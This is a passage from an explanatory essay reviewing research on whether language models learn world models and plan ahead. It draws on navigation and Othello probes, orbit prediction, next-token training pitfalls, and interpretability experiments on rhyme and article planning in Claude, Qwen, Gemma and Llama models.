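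Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. Two drivers who reach one corner by different roads, with the same destination, have the same options from there. The network scored 0.10 on a measure where 1 means that a model always gives such drivers the same options. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the directions of another network, which had been trained on random walks, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

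This matters when a driver has to take a detour. Without detours, 99% of the journeys produced by the network trained on shortest routes were valid. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns chosen at random, that fell to 69%, and when they replaced half, no journey was valid. For the network trained on random walks, 97% of journeys were valid even with half the turns replaced. Random walks include streets that the shortest routes leave out, so that network had to learn more of the city.

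The same tests gave mixed results on Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games passed, but a second one, trained on championship games, failed as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced it into unexpected moves. They also gave GPT-4 seating puzzles with three people and three chairs, and it solved all of them. But two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements open should also allow the same further statements, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on a test of this.

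A network can therefore encode a current location accurately enough for a probe to recover it and still lack a consistent map. This weakens the inference from good prediction to a world model. It also means that a successful probe is weak evidence of such a model without further tests.

### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion shows the difference between predicting and explaining. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits, then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information, which should reveal its assumptions about the world. The model predicted the planets' paths very accurately. But when they had it predict forces and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its answers, the formula was a nonsensical law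 of gravity.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a GPT-2-sized network and 20 billion tokens of training data, and tries to explain it by the network's inductive biases. One reason for the failure is that the task hardly requires Newton's laws. Someone who knows the shape of an ellipse can predict where Mars will be next month without knowing about gravity. The network may well have modeled something, such as the shapes of orbits, but it didn't have to find Newton's laws to predict accurately.

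The newest study suggests that how developers present data can decide the outcome. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions such as "left" and "right" that undo each other. They trained networks on 95% of the possible moves. The remaining 5% followed logically from those. For example, if "left" leads from 1 to 2, then "right" must lead from 2 to 1.

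Networks trained on paths that showed every intermediate state learned all the moves in their training data but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Larger networks and longer training did not help. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, the networks had to combine several actions before checking their position, and their average accuracy on the missing moves rose to 96% for three kinds of rule. Accuracy dropped quickly as moves took more steps to infer, from 95% for one step to 49% for two.

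Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect in language models with up to 4 billion weights, which they trained on sentences about the family relationships of 512 renamed people. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never worked out the missing relationships, while those trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" reached 73% accuracy on grandparents. Neither wording taught the models to infer a child from a parent, which was the failure Marcus complained about in the Mary Pfeiffer example. The models learned by ordinary next-token prediction with both wordings, so the task alone does not determine what a model learns.

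Sutskever could reply that a network that fails on detours or missing moves isn't predicting well in those cases, so it has not yet learned to predict "well enough". That reply protects his argument but makes it hard to test, much as the phrase "sufficiently sensitive test" did for Bender and Koller's.

### Later results and later views

In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever whether a system that learns to imitate people could ever surpass them. Sutskever thought it might, because a good enough predictor could work out what an imaginary person with far greater ability would do. AI systems have since gone beyond what anyone had written down. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

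Nobody could have found that proof by looking up a similar sentence, so it is strong evidence of ability, but it is poor evidence about prediction because post-training now contributes so much to what models can do. In the Huang interview, Sutskever said that post-training shapes how a model behaves and does not give it new knowledge. By November 2025, he thought that companies might be using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

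Sutskever had by then left OpenAI for his own company, SSI, and sounded less sure of what pretraining could achieve. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he still describes the training data as the world "as projected by people onto text", but he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when someone complains about the second. He compares models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than a talented one who practised for 100. He says that a fifteen-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data, knows much less but knows it more deeply. He no longer expects a hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything.

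This fits the Manhattan results better than his 2023 remarks do. It doesn't contradict those remarks, since a model can represent much of the world and still use that representation unreliably.

At the Ai4 conference, according to R&D World, Hinton said that he built a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and that large language models are now the best available model of how people understand language. In 2023 he was willing to call both chatbots and journalists autocomplete. He now says that "it's not just autocomplete", because the network predicts the next word from features of the words before it. That describes how the network computes its predictions, but whether people understand language in the same way is a question about brains, which experiments on models of Othello or Manhattan cannot answer.

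## Experiments on whether language models plan ahead

The Othello network represented a board that its input never showed. Researchers have also looked inside language models for representations of words that the models have not written yet. These experiments bear on the dispute because "just predicting the next token" suggests that a model never plans more than one word ahead.

### What training rewards

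A language model has a small reason to look ahead when it predicts "a" or "an", because the correct choice depends on the word that follows. For example, "Someone who studies the stars is" most likely continues with "an astronomer", so the model should predict "an" rather than "a".

Suppose that "a" follows in 80% of such sentences and "an" in 20%. A model that relies on those frequencies alone has an average loss of 0.72 bits on the article. One that anticipates the noun, and so gives the right article a probability of 0.95, has a loss of 0.07 bits. The loss formula scores only the next token, but lowering the loss here takes information about a later one. (A model could also learn a direct link from "stars" to "an", so the right article alone does not prove that it anticipated "astronomer".)

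Teacher forcing, the standard pretraining method, weakens this reward because it gives the model the correct earlier words, whatever the model itself would have written. If the text contains "an astronomer", a model that favors "a" has a high loss on that one token, but it then receives "an" and can easily predict "astronomer".

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a puzzle in which this is a serious problem. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and one of them ends at the goal. The model gets a shuffled list of the links between points and must write the route from the center to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because it requires following the paths to their ends or working back from the goal. After that, each point has a single link leading outward, so the model can find the previous point in the list and copy the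 next point from that link.

Since training always supplied the correct previous point, the networks learned to copy and never learned the first step. After 200,000 training examples, they solved new puzzles about as often as someone guessing, or one time in five when there were five paths. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a wrong first step, most followed that path to the wrong end almost every time. Yet networks that wrote the route backwards, starting from the goal, learned the puzzle well, so the usual way of training had kept the others from learning a task they were able to learn.

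This differs from a more familiar objection, made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that small errors add up. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model may still have learned a good plan and only fail to carry it out, in which case checking and backtracking could correct its errors. In their puzzle, the model never learns such a plan. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how the two problems can combine. A model that never learned the first step gets it wrong when it writes on its own, which leads to further errors.

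They suspect that something similar happens with novels. An author has to have the backstory in mind when introducing the conflict, but a model that is given both can learn to write the resolution without learning how to set it up. They have not tested this, and the puzzle differs from ordinary prose in that half a solution is useless, whereas even a vague idea of the coming noun helps a model choose between "a" and "an".

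### The starving rabbit

Rhyming verse requires looking further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, writes couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write a rhyming line that ends in "rabbit" by choosing plausible words until near the end, then finding one that fits both the sense and the rhyme. It could also choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it.

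Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise. To check, they trained a second network to imitate Claude's internal computation using 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. They traced the connections between features to form a hypothesis about where "rabbit" came from, then tested it by changing activations in Claude itself.

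Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, which marks the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer contained a comparison, which fits their finding that the "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like". When they injected a feature for "green" from another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. Making the change at other tokens did not affect the ending.

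They repeated the injections on a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, injecting "rabbit" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The 70% figure measures how often Claude can write towards a word that the researchers chose. They found features for words Claude had chosen itself in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either Claude does not always plan or their tools missed some of the plans.

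The researchers say their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to present successes, which they rightly call "existence proofs". The couplet experiments are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, because the interventions changed what it wrote, but they don't show how common planning is in other kinds of writing.

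Anthropic's public account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), was bolder. It said that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", and that the team had set out to show the opposite. Perrigo's TIME article, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, contrasted the discovery with the view that AI models are "merely sophisticated autocomplete machines". Chris Olah, the Anthropic cofounder who led the research, told Perrigo that some people believe models understand just as people do, while others see fancy autocomplete. He thought both groups really wanted to ask about mechanism but lacked the language to do so.

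Olah's point is fair, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had been post-trained, so its rhymes do not show what prediction alone can produce. Anthropic has also not released the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. Both are reasons to look at open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Reading a plan and changing it

As in the Manhattan experiment, a successful probe proves little by itself. A probe may be able to predict a later word from a model's current activations even if the model hasn't planned that word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but continuing the series requires no planning.

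They therefore define planning by what a representation causes, which can be tested only by intervention. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

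Hanna and Ameisen tested whether language models plan a noun before choosing "a" or "an" in front of it. They gave Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". The models had internal features for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the models worse at producing "an", and boosting them to five times their usual strength corrected many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change made much difference where "a" was correct, presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

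The smaller models sometimes had the information but failed to use it. For example, they could work out how many dogs were left in a simple story and still write "there are 1 dog".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of planning much more widely, in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which had 1 billion weights. In one experiment they asked questions with answers like "an eye" or "a heart". They averaged a model's activations over questions about each noun, then added the difference between the averages at the question mark of a new question. Shifting the activations from "eye" towards "heart" made the model use "an" less often and "a" more often. This is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen models, because Maar and colleagues measured whether the article shifted in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen counted how often the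 article was right.

The sample also included the base version of nearly every model. The base models showed planning too, though it was weaker than in the post-trained versions. They are therefore better evidence than Claude that next-token prediction alone can produce planning.

### Why the couplet studies disagree

Maar and colleagues used the same method on couplets, with ten rhyme sounds. They changed the activations at the last word of the first line to resemble those for a different sound. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

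Improvisation could also produce that result. If a model looked back at the first line only when it reached the end of the second, changing the word it looked back at would still change the rhyme. Evidence for planning therefore has to come from the words in the second line that precede the rhyme. Maar and colleagues took the second lines that the models had written, deleted the first line and the final word, and had each model supply the final word again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing indicated that the text was verse.

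In one of their examples, Gemma2 9B, a Google model, had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers pushed it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so everything after the first two words changed. Some of this effect may come from a change of topic, since "light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound.

Hanna and Ameisen made a more demanding comparison on Qwen-3 and found little backward planning, in which a model writes a line to lead up to a rhyme it has already chosen. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The best of these models normally rhymed about 60% of the time. They then gave each model two unfinished second lines, the original and the one it had written under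 the new rhyme's influence, and kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with both. If it had been planning backward, the line written under the new rhyme's influence should have led to that rhyme more often.

The continued push may have hidden a small contribution from the words themselves, which Maar and colleagues' test would have detected. But tracing the features also suggested that Qwen-3 usually begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that mark the approaching line ending become active, and the model retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", is active slightly earlier and helps set up a phrase like "in the night".

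The conclusion also depends on where in the text researchers intervene. Finding the rhyme represented at the last word of the first line is unsurprising, because that word has the rhyming sound. The line break has no sound, so if the rhyme is represented there, the network must have moved it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families move the rhyme information to the line break and whether they then use it.

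A probe at the line break could predict the rhyming word in the largest model of each family, and the signal was stronger in larger models. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the models seem to collect this information specifically for verse.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a first line that ended in another word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the new rhyme 63% of the time, with a wide 95% confidence interval (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of lines. In the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. Changing the last word of the first line did redirect the rhyme in nearly all of them, so these models rely on the word itself throughout the second line. A study that used only probes would have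 wrongly concluded that several models use a plan at the line break.

Gemma-3-27B does use it. About halfway through its layers, the last word's influence drops and the line break's influence rises. Ma and Rui traced nearly all of this transfer to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another.

These results fit those of Maar and colleagues better than the headlines suggest. Maar and colleagues could also redirect the rhyme at the last word in every model they tested, but they could do so at the line break mainly in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui did not test. Maar and colleagues count a model that works from the last word as planning if the words between it and the rhyme also change. Ma and Rui looked for a plan at the line break and measured only the rhyme.

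*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest criteria. The model must have a feature for a specific later word, and suppressing that feature early must change the next word and at least one word after it, and remove the later word from the output. A model that represents only a rhyme's sound would fail this test. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Gemma-3-27B, produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" had no effect until the final word, so the model had improvised.

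The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In the programming language Python, this means writing a comma and then an instruction containing the number 1. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Of 60 tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, and could not label the rest as either. The base version also planned, but sometimes towards the wrong word. It solved all 11 improvising tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

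Post-training therefore seems to improve planning that already exists. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this may be partly because a model in reinforcement learning has to continue from its own words, so a badly chosen "a" spoils what follows, whereas in pretraining the correct text replaces the model's choice. The open models in these experiments had at most 70 billion weights, and planning tended to increase with size, so their failures are weak evidence about the much larger systems of late 2026.

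### What planning bears on

Together, the interventions show that planning is part of how these models compute the probabilities for the next token, which rules out the view that their computation never extends past the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "like" partly because of the planned word "rabbit", six words after the start of the line, and much smaller models choose "an" because of the noun that will follow.

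This also makes it hard to defend the 2021 description of a language model as "haphazardly" stitching forms together, at least for lines like these. The experiments don't refute the rest of the description, that it does so "without any reference to meaning". A rhyme relates one form to another, and so does the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound. None of the experiments tested for a link to communicative intent, which Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires.

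The experiments also only partly support Sutskever's claim. Learning to predict text can lead a network to develop mechanisms that nobody would guess from the training task, but a plan to write "rabbit" represents a word and does not have to include anything about rabbits. If A and B had sent each other enough verse, the octopus could have learned to plan rhymes without ever seeing a rabbit.
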